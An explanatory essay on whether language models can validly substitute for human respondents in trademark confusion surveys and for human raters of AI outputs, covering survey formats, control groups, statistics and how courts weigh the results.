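# Can language models validly substitute for human judges of perception and confusion?

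## What would it mean for a language model to replace a human judge?

Trademark confusion surveys measure how often shoppers mistake one company's product for another's. For example, an interviewer might show a longtime buyer of Eveready batteries a lamp marked Ever-Ready and ask who makes it. She names the battery company, but an unrelated firm imports the lamp. *Consumer Uncertainty in Trademark Law* (Beebe, Germano and colleagues, 2023) recounts the real dispute behind this example. Union Carbide, the maker of Eveready batteries, submitted two surveys in court, one on lamps and one on light bulbs. In 1976 a federal appeals court reversed a ruling against the company on confusion, and wrote that it would not have done so without the surveys.

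Suppose someone gives a language model the same photograph and question. If the model answers that a separate importer sells the lamp, it is correct but a poor substitute for the shopper, because the survey is meant to count mistakes like hers. If the model names the battery company, its answer matches hers, but it is hard to tell why. It may have predicted what shoppers would say, made the same mistake itself, or repeated something from a court opinion in its training data.

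Under the U.S. Code, a trademark can be any "word, name, symbol, or device" that distinguishes one seller's goods from another's and indicates where they come from, even if buyers do not know the source by name. A buyer of Eveready batteries need not have heard of Union Carbide, as long as she can tell from the mark that these batteries come from the same place as the last ones.

The central issue in an infringement case is likelihood of confusion, meaning whether an appreciable number of ordinary buyers would mistake who makes, sponsors or approves a product. According to Beebe and colleagues, courts typically look for confusion among 20 to 25 percent of the relevant buyers and sometimes accept as little as 15 percent, so a seller can lose even if most buyers are not confused. Survey experts call the population whose perception matters the universe, and in some disputes it includes everyone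 who has bought or might buy that kind of product. *Reference Guide on Survey Research* (Diamond, Kugler and Druckman, 2025), a text for US judges, explains that measuring confusion requires less precision than election polling, because an expert has to distinguish roughly 20 percent from 5 or 40 percent, while a pollster may have to distinguish 49 percent from 51 percent.

A language model is a computer program that has learned statistical patterns from a very large body of text and uses them to reply to what a user types or, in many current systems, shows it. A simulated respondent is a language model prompted or trained to answer a survey as a person, or a population, would. Researchers also speak of "silicon samples" and "synthetic respondents". NIM's *Leaving Insight to Digital Twins?* describes a version in which a market researcher asks the model to answer "as if" it were a consumer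 with a particular demographic profile, and so builds a dataset of virtual people. In *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026) mostly give the model a description of a population, a question and its answer options, and ask what percentage would choose each option, instead of simulating individuals.

Language models are attractive mainly because they are cheaper than human judges. Weemaes, Sappenfield and Giri (2026), in *Synthetic surveys as early-stage analytical tools for survey work in litigation*, point out that human surveys are slow and expensive and that nobody can predict their results with certainty. Writing for lawyers from a litigation consultancy, they propose using synthetic surveys to decide whether and how to run a human one, but not as evidence. A recent study by the International Trademark Association, discussed in its *AI and Trademarks* (2026),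 goes further and considers how AI might assist the analysis of likelihood of confusion itself. A language model will almost always produce something that reads like a survey answer, and *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) repeats a worry from earlier work in psychology and cognitive science that people will mistake linguistic plausibility for validity.

### Estimating a share and giving a verdict

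Replacing a human judge can mean doing either of two different jobs. One is estimating a share, such as the percentage of lamp buyers who would name the battery company, which is what a survey sample does. The other is giving a verdict on a single item, such as whether a chatbot's answer is safe or whether one summary is better than another. Human raters, whom AI developers pay or ask to judge the quality, safety or truth of AI outputs, give verdicts. So do most AI evaluators, which are models that score or rank AI outputs in a rater's place.

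A model can often match individual buyers' answers and still be bad at estimating how many buyers are confused. Suppose 25 percent of buyers would name the battery company. A model that gives the unconfused answer for every buyer would agree with a randomly chosen real buyer 75 percent of the time, but it would estimate confusion at zero, which would leave Union Carbide with no case.

If a quarter of real buyers are confused, a model that assigns the confused answer to a random quarter of its simulated buyers gets the share exactly right. When simulated and real buyers are paired one by one, they agree if both are confused (0.25 × 0.25) or neither is (0.75 × 0.75), which comes to 62.5 percent of pairs. A model that always answers "not confused" agrees with 75 percent of real buyers, even though it estimates the share at zero. For any share p between zero and one half, always giving the majority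 answer increases individual agreement by p(1 − 2p) over random assignment but underestimates the share by p.

The two jobs also differ in which mistakes matter. In an estimate, errors about individuals can cancel. If a model wrongly counts ten buyers as confused and ten others as not confused, the total is still right. Errors in verdicts don't cancel, because if an evaluator passes an unsafe answer, a later mistake in the other direction doesn't correct it. But a slight bias in one direction may change only a few verdicts and still push an estimated share across the threshold that decides a lawsuit.

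### What people say, what is true, and what they ought to say

For either job, someone has to choose whether to check the model's answer against what people say, what is true, or what a reasonable person ought to say. The choice hardly matters on the many questions where these coincide, but it does matter for confusion, where they differ.

Beebe, Germano and colleagues (2023), in *Incorporating Uncertainty in Trademark Surveys*, give a hypothetical example that separates the true answer, the answer respondents should give, and the answer they do give. A survey shows a new household cleanser called AJAR, which may not be in shops yet, beside the best-selling AJAX. The interviewer asks whether the same company or different companies put them out, and allows "Don't know". The true answer is different companies. Beebe and colleagues argue that most respondents should say "Don't know", since people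 who have never come across AJAR can't know who puts it out. In practice, few people choose "Don't know" in surveys of this kind, and some of those who pick a definite answer are guessing.

A language model that always gives the correct answer cannot measure confusion, because the correct answer is by definition the one given by someone who is not confused. Correctness is therefore the wrong target here, although a higher score for correct answers normally means a better model in AI testing. The first survey evidence in an American trademark case, which Coca-Cola submitted in its dispute with Chero-Cola, illustrates the problem. The psychologist Richard Paynter showed each participant twenty slips of paper with brand names typed on them, including Coca-Cola. He then showed forty slips, with Chero-Cola in Coca-Cola's place, and asked which names the participant had seen before. Twenty-eight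 percent mistook Chero-Cola for Coca-Cola. A language model with the first twenty names still in its input could look them up. It would then score perfectly, and its answers would give a confusion rate of zero.

Trademark law protects reasonable buyers from confusion, not every buyer. One appeals court described them as "reasonably prudent purchasers exercising ordinary care". According to the conference notes in *IPSC Breakout Session 3 Trademark Confusion & Consumer Perception* (2026), the scholar Mark McKenna put the standard as a substantial number of *reasonable* consumers, and compared negligence law, where judges are more willing to consider for themselves what is reasonable. On that view, a careless buyer could be confused without that confusion counting. A confusion survey collects respondents' own answers, not their opinions about what a reasonable buyer would think, and the court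 decides what to make of them. A simulated respondent instructed to be reasonable would therefore be making a judgment that belongs to the court.

People who build training data for AI face a similar choice, often without noticing it. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) distinguish descriptive labels, which record what annotators themselves believe, from prescriptive labels, which record how annotators apply someone else's written standard. They had three groups of twenty people label the same 200 Twitter posts. Annotators who were asked "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" agreed with one another 74 percent of the time on average. Annotators who were given detailed guidelines and asked whether each post met the criteria for hate speech agreed 94 percent of the time. A control group was asked about the criteria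 but given only a short definition, and its members agreed 72.5 percent of the time, so the detailed guidelines produced the consensus. Neither set of labels is the accurate one, because they record different things. A model trained on the descriptive labels would learn how people feel about the posts, while one trained on the prescriptive labels would learn to apply the guidelines.

Collecting plain facts from people and applying the rule mechanically afterwards does not avoid the choice, because it can give different results from asking people to judge the rule directly. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Judging facts, judging norms*, using invented rules for clothing, school meals, pets and online comments. Some participants said whether an item had certain features, such as high sugar content in a meal. Others saw a rule against those features and said whether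 the item broke it. The feature answers implied more violations than people found when they judged the rule directly, by an average of 15 to 20 percentage points for meals and pets and by less than 8 for clothing and comments. Both sets of answers came from people, and neither is simply the truth, because they answer different questions. Models trained on the feature answers also found too many violations compared with the direct judgments.

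An overseer of AI, someone who has to decide whether a system's outputs are true or safe, usually wants to remove human error. Balagopalan and colleagues list hopes for automated judgment, including that it will eliminate failures such as people's inability to ignore irrelevant facts. If human raters favour long answers regardless of content, the overseer wants an evaluator that does not. The trademark expert, however, needs simulated shoppers to reproduce human error, mistaking a similar name for the original exactly as often as real shoppers do.

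There are exceptions on the overseer's side. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) is about whether people can verify an AI system's answers, and it compares model raters with 19 undergraduates on mathematics problems to find which models judge most like people. A rater that caught every error would spoil that measurement, just as a shopper who was never fooled by a label would spoil a confusion survey.

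### Validity, reliability and memorisation

Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures what it is said to measure. A survey loses some of it whenever a respondent with no opinion picks "same company" at random and the expert counts them as a confused buyer. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) applies the idea to AI evaluators, requiring that a verdict stay the same when an edit leaves the relevant quality alone and change when a minimal edit alters that quality. Both requirements also apply to simulated shoppers. The share who name the battery company should stay the same if the photo shows the lamp on a different table, and should drop if the label no longer resembles "Eveready". Trademark experts commonly test the second requirement within the survey by showing a control group a similar product without the disputed feature.

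Test-retest reliability is how closely a measure's results agree when it is repeated. If a survey finds 24 percent confusion in March and 11 percent in April, with the same people and the same lamp, nobody should rely on either figure. But a reliable measure is not necessarily valid. A textbook from the University of Groningen introduces the two ideas with a bathroom scale. A scale that reads ten pounds too high every morning is perfectly reliable and still wrong. Similarly, a model that names the battery company for every lamp it is shown is reliable, but its answers are not a valid measure of confusion.

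Reliability also limits how closely anything can be shown to match the human measure. Suppose experts ran confusion surveys on many products, repeated them all, and found that the two rounds correlated at 0.81. On the usual assumption that each result is a true value plus independent noise, a flawless predictor of the true values would correlate with either round at only 0.9, the square root of 0.81. A shortfall below 0.9 might be due to the model, but the gap between 0.9 and 1 is due to noise in the surveys. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) applies a stricter rule of thumb to AI evaluators: one cannot reasonably expect a model to agree with human raters more than they agree among themselves. That seems slightly too strict, because the flawless predictor in this example agrees with each round at 0.9, while the rounds agree with each other at only 0.81.

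In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three model judges scored legal analyses for comprehensiveness. They agreed with one another far more than three human annotators did, but each model's scores agreed only weakly with the human average. The paper correctly concludes that reliability is not validity. However, the humans barely agreed among themselves on comprehensiveness, so their average was noisy, and even an ideal judge would have matched it only moderately.

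Memorisation occurs when a model recalls a published result from its training data instead of predicting it. Paynter's 28 percent figure for Chero-Cola is in print, so a model that gives the same figure may have inferred it from how alike the names look, or may have recalled it from a law review. The answer alone is not enough to tell which. Bang and colleagues address this by testing models on polls conducted after every model's training had ended, as well as on older surveys whose results may have been in the training data. The difference matters because a lawyer would most want a simulated survey for a new product, which has no published result to recall.

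The question is under what conditions a language model's answers can validly replace human ones for a particular job and target, and what evidence would establish that. Trademark surveys are a demanding test because they measure a perception that is often mistaken, courts have criticised their design since at least the 1960s, and the resulting percentage can decide a case. The answer also matters for AI oversight, since an evaluator that imitates human raters closely enough to share their confusion may pass the same mistakes on to the systems it judges.

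## How do trademark surveys measure confusion?

To run a confusion survey, an expert decides whom to question, screens out everyone else, shows the respondents a product and asks who makes it. The expert then sorts the answers into confused and not confused, and subtracts the share who would have given a confused answer anyway. Each of these choices can change the final percentage, and opposing lawyers can challenge any of them.

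### Choosing and screening respondents

The right universe, or population to sample, depends on who could make the harmful mistake. In forward confusion, the usual claim, buyers mistake a newer product for an older company's. Adidas, for example, accused Skechers of selling a shoe that people would mistake for the Adidas Stan Smith. Giri and Herscovici (2023), in *The Use of Surveys in Lanham Act Cases*, a guide to surveys under the federal trademark statute, explain that a survey for this claim has to include Skechers's customers, since only they could buy the Skechers shoe by mistake. In reverse confusion, buyers mistake the older company's product for the newer company's. Wreal, which owned the name FyreTV, made that claim after Amazon began using Fire TV. For this claim, the expert samples the older company's existing and potential customers.

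In *Union Carbide Corporation v. Ever-Ready Incorporated*, Judge Pell (1976) accepted a survey of the general population by Union Carbide's expert because almost anyone might have bought bulbs, lamps, batteries or flashlights. For most products the universe, meaning the population whose views are relevant, is narrower, and leaving out part of it can distort the result. Diamond and colleagues describe a survey about the look of a running shoe that questions only spectators and participants at running events. These people know more about shoes than most buyers do, so the survey would probably overstate how strongly the design identifies its maker, and nobody could say by how much. Including people outside the universe is usually easier to fix, because the expert can drop them if they are identifiable in the data.

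Screening questions keep out people who don't belong to the universe. Union Carbide's interviewers used one to exclude anyone in the lamp or bulb industry. A screener also must not reveal what the survey is about. Diamond and colleagues give the example of a survey on whether people confuse Sun Time orange juice with Sunshine. The interviewer can ask which brands someone has bought recently, but not whether she buys Sunshine, because that might supply a name she would not have thought of herself. A similar problem arose in a dispute between the drug companies Pfizer and Astra. Interviewers asked physicians whether they prescribed particular drugs, and then asked what came to mind when they heard the letters "XL". The court found that the first question had conditioned the physicians to answer with the name of a drug instead of the letters' ordinary meaning, "long acting".

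### The Eveready format

An Eveready survey shows people only the later product and asks who makes it, so any confusion must come from memory. Union Carbide showed 1,009 people a picture of the Ever-Ready lamp in one survey and 1,014 people a package of Ever-Ready bulbs in another. In the lamp survey, interviewers asked "Who do you think puts out the lamp shown here?" and "What makes you think so?" Then they asked people to name "any other products put out by the same concern".

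That last request produced nearly all the confusion. Only 6 people named Union Carbide as the lamp's maker, but another 551 named Union Carbide products, such as batteries, as coming from the same company. The expert counted all 557 people, or 55.2 percent, as confused. The second group counts because buyers can be mistaken about where a product comes from without knowing the brand owner's name.

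Ever-Ready argued that the bulb survey showed almost no confusion. It counted 977 of 1,014 people as not confused: 635 who had correctly said that "Ever-Ready" put out the bulbs because the package said so, 179 who didn't know, 140 who named General Electric or some other firm, and 23 who identified the right company in Chicago. Union Carbide found 55 percent confusion in the same interviews because it also counted the answers about other products. Pell sided with Union Carbide, since a person can read the name off the package and still think it is the battery brand.

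The two sides also disagreed about whether the questions were leading. Of the 179 people who didn't know who made the bulbs, 48 went on to name batteries or flashlights. The trial judge saw this as a reason to distrust the survey. In an earlier case about Cadillac boats, another judge called a very similar follow-up a "classic example of a leading question", because it drew opinions from people who had none moments earlier. Pell replied that the 48 answers could equally have come from buyers who knew the brand but not its owner, and that the interviewers had never mentioned Union Carbide's products.

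Pell did agree that one question was improper. The bulb interviewers had asked about advertising, and Ever-Ready hardly advertised its bulbs while Union Carbide advertised heavily, so the question was likely to remind people only of Union Carbide. Without the 57 people whom the expert had included solely because of their answers to that question, the share counted as confused fell from 60.6 to 55.0 percent. Even the lower figure may be slightly too high, because the question came just before interviewers asked about other products, but Pell thought any such bias was small.

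According to National Law Review's *Measuring Likelihood of Confusion* (2026), experts often use the Eveready format when the older brand is well known, because respondents have to recall it without help. They have also added questions to the format. National Law Review's *Three Tips for Asking the Right Questions in Litigation Surveys* (2025) describes a survey for Starbucks that first asked for the name of the company, then whether the shop's owner was connected or affiliated with any other company, and finally about permission or approval. The added questions identify people who know that two companies are separate but think one has licensed the other.

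### The Squirt format

In a Squirt survey, respondents see both parties' products, together or in sequence, and say whether they think the products are connected, so the method works for brands they have never encountered. The name comes from Squirt, a grapefruit soda whose owner sued Seven-Up over a lemonade drink called Quirst. In *SquirtCo v. Seven-Up Company*, Judge McMillian (1980) describes two surveys of women aged 25 and older.

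In Chicago, where Quirst was not on sale, interviewers stopped women leaving department stores and played them radio advertisements for Squirt, Quirst, Lysol disinfectant and Kraft cheese. They asked whether one company or two separate ones made Squirt and Quirst, and then asked "What makes you think that?" In Phoenix, where shops had stocked Quirst for about six weeks, interviewers asked the same questions of women who had bought soft drinks that day, without playing the advertisements.

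| Answer | Chicago (152 women) | Phoenix (476 women) |
|---|---|---|
| Same company | 34% | 23% |
| Different companies | 55% | 34% |
| Don't know | 11% | 43% |

Seven-Up argued that the lower "same company" figure in Phoenix meant shoppers there were learning to tell the drinks apart. But the share who said "different companies" also fell, and "don't know" rose by 32 points. Among women who gave a definite answer, 38 percent in Chicago and 41 percent in Phoenix said "same company". So the numbers don't really support Seven-Up's argument, but they don't refute it either, because the Phoenix women had not heard the advertisements.

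The trial judge then recoded the Phoenix answers using the women's explanations. Of the 110 who had said "same company", he kept the 61 whose reasons showed confusion. He added 53 who had said "different companies" but whose reasons, in his view, also showed confusion. The new total was 114 of 476, which the opinion gives as 25 percent but is closer to 24. The percentage barely changed, although nearly half of the women now counted as confused had originally said "different companies". Seven-Up called the method irrational and unprecedented. The appeals court still upheld the order against Quirst, but admitted that it might well have decided differently if the question had been its own to decide.

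Seven-Up had also commissioned a study of actual purchases. Interviewers at Phoenix grocery stores asked shoppers who had used soft-drink coupons which brand they had bought, then compared their answers with their actual purchases. Of the 70 shoppers who said they had bought Squirt, three had actually bought Quirst. The trial judge used that rate, 4.3 percent. Seven-Up's expert wanted to use 175 shoppers as the base, which would have lowered the rate to 1.7 percent.

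Later Squirt surveys often place the disputed product in a lineup. McKeown (2024) describes an example from *BillFloat Inc. v. Collins Cash Inc*, a dispute between two providers of small-business finance over the names SmartBiz and Smart Business Funding. The expert, Mark Keegan, showed 240 likely borrowers the SmartBiz website, followed by the sites of Smart Business Funding and three unrelated lenders. He asked whether each of the latter four came from the same company as SmartBiz, or was affiliated with, sponsored by or approved by it. Giri and Herscovici note that a lineup is arguably closer to what shoppers see on a store shelf, but is less suitable if the two products rarely appear near each other.

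### The Teflon format

A different kind of survey tests whether a word is still a brand name or has become the common name for a kind of product. DuPont, the maker of Teflon, sued a company that sold zippers under the name Eflon, and the company argued that "Teflon" had become an ordinary word for non-stick coatings. DuPont's interviewers explained the difference between a brand name and a common name, using "Chevrolet" and "automobile", and then asked people to classify eight names. Sixty-eight percent called Teflon a brand name and 31 percent called it a common name.

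In the zipper company's own survey, 86 percent of the women who knew about non-stick pans gave only "Teflon" as the pans' name. But people may answer that way whether they regard Teflon as a brand or as an ordinary word, so the judge relied on DuPont's survey. Courts still use DuPont's format. Diamond and colleagues cite a Utah ruling in which the court gave weight to a Teflon survey on the phrase "Festival of Trees".

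### Why surveys need a control group

Neither Union Carbide nor SquirtCo used a control group. Their percentages therefore include people who would have given a confused answer whatever the product was called. Some of these people are guessing. If 20 percent of a sample guesses at random between "same company" and "different companies," guessing alone will add about ten points of confusion for any pair of products.

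Popular brands attract wrong answers too. The 140 people who named General Electric or another firm in the bulb survey were looking at a package marked Ever-Ready. If General Electric had brought the lawsuit, many of those answers might have looked like confusion. Leading questions also create false confusion. Asking whether two companies have a connection suggests that they might, and National Law Review points out that some respondents try to be helpful and notice subtle cues in the wording. It recommends neutral phrasing ("does or does not"), a "don't know" option, and rotating the order of the answers. These precautions make false confusion less common, but they don't measure how much remains.

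A control group lets a trademark survey estimate how much confusion the disputed feature causes. The expert randomly assigns respondents to see either the disputed product or a similar product without that feature, and asks everyone the same questions. The US government's Voice of America news service used this design in a case against a man who ran a news site at thevoiceofamerica.com. According to National Law Review, one group saw his site and the other saw a version with a different name, but neither saw the government's site. The court barred him from using the name, based on the survey and other evidence.

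Net confusion is the share confused in the test group minus the share giving the same answer in the control group. Its meaning depends heavily on the control product. If the control lamp in the Eveready case had carried the name "Ever-Redy", it would have confused people for the same reason as the test lamp, so subtracting its share would have removed real confusion. If the control had been a completely different lamp, the difference between the groups might have come partly from its shape or price. Ideally the control lamp would be identical to the test lamp except for the name.

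### A worked example

Suppose an expert shows a test group of 200 people the Ever-Ready lamp and a control group of 200 others the same lamp under an unrelated name. If 50 people in the test group (25 percent) and 20 in the control group (10 percent) connect the lamp with Eveready batteries, net confusion is the difference, 15 percentage points.

The standard error measures how much this result would typically vary if the expert repeated the survey with new random samples. For a difference between two groups it is

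√(0.25 × 0.75 / 200 + 0.10 × 0.90 / 200) ≈ 0.037,

or about 3.7 points. A 95 percent confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, from roughly 8 to 22 points. The expert can be confident that the name confuses some buyers, but not that it confuses more than 15 percent of them. Halving the standard error would require four times as many respondents. If the control group had shown 20 percent instead of 10, net confusion would have been 5 points with a standard error of 4.2, which is consistent with no confusion at all, even though the test group's answers were exactly the same.

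How researchers code the answers can affect the result as much as how they choose respondents. Each person in the test group counts for half a percentage point, so recoding ten vague answers from "confused" to "not confused" would lower the result from 15 points to 10.

Subtraction only approximates the share of buyers the name confuses. Suppose the name confuses a share *c* of buyers, and 10 percent of everyone else give the confused answer for unrelated reasons. The test group's share is then *c* + 0.10(1 − *c*). Setting this equal to 0.25 gives *c* ≈ 0.167, so true confusion would be nearly 17 percent. Subtraction gives 15 percent because it removes 10 percent of all buyers, including those the name confused. The gap is small compared with the sampling error here, but it grows as background answers become more common.

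The standard error calculation also assumes random sampling, which most trademark surveys don't use. Diamond and colleagues report that these surveys usually recruit from online panels, whose members sign up to take surveys for pay. They think such a sample of relevant buyers is generally adequate for comparing randomly assigned groups, but less reliable for measuring a precise share of the population. The comparison can show that a name causes confusion, but the court also wants to know whether it confuses enough buyers to matter, which depends on the share confused.

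No fixed percentage establishes likely confusion. Pell mentions earlier cases in which 11.4, 18, 24 and 25 percent helped support a finding of likely confusion, and McMillian adds one at 15 percent. These figures are a poor guide to net confusion because the two opinions present them as shares of respondents, without mentioning a control group. A net result of 15 points is stronger evidence than 15 percent before any subtraction. The lamp result could therefore help support a finding of likely confusion, but would not guarantee one. A judge would also consider other evidence, such as how similar the names are and how carefully people buy lamps.

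### What courts require

A survey can fail in court because the judge excludes it or because the jury gives it little weight. Sixty years ago it was unclear whether US courts would accept surveys, partly because respondents could not be cross-examined, which made their answers look like hearsay. Federal Rule of Evidence 703 shifted attention to whether the survey used valid techniques. Rule 702 requires expert testimony to be relevant and reliable, and under the Supreme Court's 1993 decision in *Daubert*, the trial judge must check this before the jury hears the testimony.

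The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, has been lenient about surveys, saying judges should admit those that are relevant and follow accepted principles. In its trademark case, BillFloat, the company behind SmartBiz, objected that Keegan had questioned some of the wrong people and missed some of the right ones, that he had no separate control group, and that his control websites belonged to real lenders. McKeown held that these objections concerned the survey's weight, not its admissibility. BillFloat could raise them with the jury through its own expert, and it had done so. The jury found no likelihood of confusion.

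The appeals court asked only whether the trial judge had abused his discretion by admitting the survey, so its ruling was not an endorsement of the survey. It added that the other evidence could easily have led the jury to the same verdict. BillFloat had offered no survey of its own, and McKeown declined to rule that the jury could not draw a conclusion from that. Diamond and colleagues cite several courts that have gone further and treated a missing survey as a sign that the results would have hurt the plaintiff, which gives trademark owners a reason to commission one.

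Judges may become stricter about admitting expert testimony. Since December 2023, Rule 702 has explicitly required whoever offers an expert to show that the testimony more likely than not meets the rule's requirements, which lawyers call the preponderance standard. IADC's *New Federal Rule of Evidence Rule 702 Ninth Circuit*, from an association of defence lawyers, describes earlier Ninth Circuit rulings that left doubts about experts to the jury, and notes that one of them did not mention that standard. McKeown's opinion doesn't discuss the new wording, which took effect after the trial.

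The clearest ground for excluding a survey is that it sampled the wrong population. Diamond and colleagues describe a court that rejected a consumer survey about refrigerators because the maker sold them only to manufacturers and dealers. Another court excluded a survey on gunpowder brands because the plaintiff had handed it out at its own promotional booth at a shooting tournament. Failing to weight an unrepresentative sample can also contribute to exclusion, as it did with a survey of eligible voters in Kansas. Courts may also reject a survey if its crucial question is too unclear. In a case about a hotel walkway collapse, a Missouri court objected to asking the public about "compensatory damage trials", a phrase few people outside the law would understand.

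Opponents also often attack surveys for leading questions and missing controls, though in the BillFloat case the lack of a separate control group was not enough to exclude the survey. The expert must know how the survey was done. In a case between Munchkin and Playtex, the court excluded a survey because the expert did not know how the interviewers had conducted it, how the panel was chosen, or what statistical method produced the weights.

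## How reliable are human confusion surveys as a benchmark?

A researcher who grades a language model against a confusion survey usually has no other evidence to compare it with, whereas a jury can weigh the survey against the rest of the evidence in a case. If the survey found 24 percent confusion and the model predicts 18 percent, the model may be wrong, but a second survey of different people might also have found 18 percent. Before testing a model, it helps to know how much results vary between human surveys and why.

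### Brands that few buyers remember

Respondents in an Eveready survey have to rely on memory, so they can't connect the product with a brand they have never heard of. Lawyers have often attacked these surveys on the ground that the older brand was not "top of mind", a marketing term for brands that people name when given only the type of product. These lawyers usually represent a trademark owner whose opponent has used an Eveready survey to show that hardly anyone is confused.

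The idea owes a lot to Jerre Swann, a longtime writer on trademark surveys. In articles from 2008 and 2016, Swann tied the Eveready format to brands that are readily accessible in buyers' memories, which he sometimes called top of mind. He argued that buyers can confuse a lesser-known brand with another only if they are likely to come across both close together, which is the situation a Squirt survey imitates. In 2019, Swann and R. Charles Henn clarified that a brand doesn't have to be top of mind, because a similar name can remind people of it.

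Hal Poret, who has conducted more than 500 trademark surveys, tested the top-of-mind rule in *The Trademark Reporter* (2019). He first asked 300 buyers each of soda, athletic sneakers and breakfast cereal to list every brand in that category they had seen or heard of. About 90 percent listed Coca-Cola, but only 6.3 percent listed Fanta, 5.3 percent Fila and 3 percent Kix. He then showed new groups of 200 people the same name or a similar one in plain text: FANTA for juice, PHEELA for sneakers or KIXX for snack bars. He asked them what other products the brand put out, and whether any other company was affiliated with the product or had sponsored or approved it. Between 25 and 56 percent gave answers that pointed to the older brand.

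Bruce Isaacson and Keith Botner replied in *The Trademark Reporter* (2021) that awareness does matter, but that Poret had measured the wrong kind. They asked 571 people the same open question, then showed them a list of brands and asked which they had seen or heard of. Marketers call the first measure unaided awareness and the second aided awareness. Isaacson and Botner then ran Eveready surveys of 100 people each on three brands that few people had recognised. The table combines their awareness figures with the confusion rates from both experiments.

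| Name shown | Older brand | Unaided awareness | Aided awareness | Counted as confused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FANTA juice | Fanta soda | 27.5% | 93.0% | 56.0% |
| PHEELA sneakers | Fila sneakers | 8.4% | 78.9% | 30.5% |
| KIXX snack bars | Kix cereal | 3.9% | 79.5% | 25.0% |
| JONES juice | Jones soda | 3.0% | 35.5% | 18.0% |
| PF PHLYERS sneakers | PF Flyers sneakers | 0.6% | 30.1% | 5.0% |
| MAEPOE snack bars | Maypo cereal | 0.0% | 19.0% | 0.0% |

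Hardly anyone thinks of Kix unprompted, but most people recognise it, which is enough for a similar name to remind them of it. Isaacson and Botner conclude that an Eveready survey will not find substantial confusion with a brand that few people recognise.

The JONES result fits that conclusion less well, because 18 percent is more than the 15 percent some courts have accepted. However, the count includes anyone who mentioned soda, and someone who has never heard of Jones might guess that a juice company also sells soda. Poret's counts have the same weakness, since "soda" was enough for FANTA and "cereal" was enough for KIXX. Neither experiment had a control group. Poret argues that this doesn't matter, because critics worried that Eveready surveys would find too little confusion, not too much. That is a fair answer to the claim that these surveys can't register lesser-known brands, but without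 a control group the real confusion rates remain unknown. A control group that saw juice with an unrelated name would show how many people say "soda" anyway.

The experiments also don't show how much confusion the Eveready format misses, because neither included a Squirt survey of the same brands. Four out of five people in the awareness survey did not recognise Maypo, so an Eveready survey could not have found them confused. Some of them might still have been confused in a shop that stocked both products.

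However, a survey that finds no confusion can be correct. Poret describes a dispute over the name VIVE, which one company used for simulation software sold mainly to NASA and the Department of Veterans Affairs, and another used for a virtual reality headset. An Eveready survey of headset buyers found no confusion. The buyers had probably never heard of the software and were unlikely to come across it while shopping, so they had no reason to confuse the two.

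Even asking people which sodas they can name gave unstable results. Poret found that 6.3 percent of respondents named Fanta unprompted, while Isaacson and Botner found 27.5 percent with nearly the same question. Random sampling can't plausibly explain this 21-point gap, which is about six standard errors for groups of 300 and 200 people. Isaacson and Botner don't know the reason, and note that they lack details such as the demographics of Poret's sample. The two surveys agreed much more closely on Kix and Fila.

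### How sure are the people who count as confused?

A standard survey records whether respondents connect two products, but not how confident they are. Beebe and colleagues added measures of certainty to all three main survey formats. They used products from real disputes and recruited respondents through Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a website where people did small tasks for pay.

In their Teflon survey, they asked 242 snack buyers whether PRETZEL CRISPS was a brand name or a generic name. One group of 81 chose between those answers and "Don't know", then rated how likely their answer was to be correct. Sixty-three percent called the name generic and 27 percent called it a brand, but nearly half of the group either answered "Don't know", admitted to guessing, or rated their answer only "somewhat likely correct". The other groups answered on a seven-point scale or a slider from 0 to 100,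 with a similar split and similar uncertainty. On the slider, however, the boundary between sure and unsure is arbitrary.

For the Squirt format, 201 people saw pictures of two flavoured vodkas, Johnny Love and Pucker, whose labels both show a pair of lips. The pictures stayed on the screen while respondents said whether the same company or different companies put out the vodkas. One group answered in the usual way and then rated their certainty, and the other answered on a seven-point scale.

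The much larger Eveready experiment copied a survey of 400 people that Anheuser-Busch, the maker of Budweiser, had used to oppose the registration of WINEBUD as a trademark for wine. Beebe and colleagues asked 1,034 wine buyers which company put out WINEBUD, whether that company was affiliated with any other, and whether any other company had approved or sponsored the wine. After each answer, respondents rated how likely it was to be correct. Of the 183 people who named Anheuser-Busch or one of its brands, 81 said they were just guessing and only 2 said they were definitely correct.

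| Survey | Answer | Everyone who gave it | Only those "very likely" or "definitely" right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teflon, PRETZEL CRISPS | Brand name | 27.2% | about 16% |
| Squirt, vodka, usual answers | Same company | 24.5% | 15.7% |
| Squirt, vodka, seven-point scale | Same company | 35.4% | 19.2% |
| Eveready, WINEBUD | Anheuser-Busch | 17.7% | 3.7% |

Beebe and colleagues infer that courts should count only people in the top two categories of certainty. Under that rule, the vodka results would drop from a level that usually supports a finding of confusion to one that most courts would find too low, and the WINEBUD result would almost disappear. They also suggest that weak confusion might justify a milder remedy, such as a disclaimer on the label, instead of banning the name.

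Their case depends on whether weak beliefs affect what people buy. They cite research showing that strongly held beliefs predict behaviour better, and point out that a real shop gives buyers more information than a survey does. But they did not observe any purchases in their experiments. A shopper who thinks WINEBUD is only "somewhat likely" to come from Budweiser might still buy a cheap bottle for that reason. Respondents may also use "somewhat likely correct" to mean their answer is probably right, in which case they do believe the companies are connected.

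A control group would not solve this problem, because it shows whether the name caused an answer, not how sure the respondent was. Suppose a control group saw the same wine under a name without "bud" in it. Few people would guess Anheuser-Busch, so subtracting their share to get net confusion would leave most of the 17.7 percent in place. The name WINEBUD did cause those guesses, but a certainty question would show that the people who made them had little confidence in them.

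The first American trademark survey, Paynter's Chero-Cola experiment, also asked about certainty, and 81.8 percent of the people who mistook the name for Coca-Cola said they were "absolutely certain". But Paynter had asked them which names they had just seen, and people can be very sure of a false memory. WINEBUD respondents instead had to name the company behind a product they had probably never seen before.

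### What happens when someone repeats a survey

Two of the experiments by Beebe and colleagues also serve as replications of surveys from litigation. Snyder's Lance, which sells Pretzel Crisps, had hired the survey expert Deborah Jay, who found that 55 percent of respondents thought the name was a brand. Beebe and colleagues used the same screening questions and nearly the same survey but found 27 percent, so the two results support opposite answers to whether most consumers see the name as a brand. The second survey had only 81 respondents, so its 95 percent confidence interval is wide, from about 17 to 37 percent, but it is still well below 55 percent.

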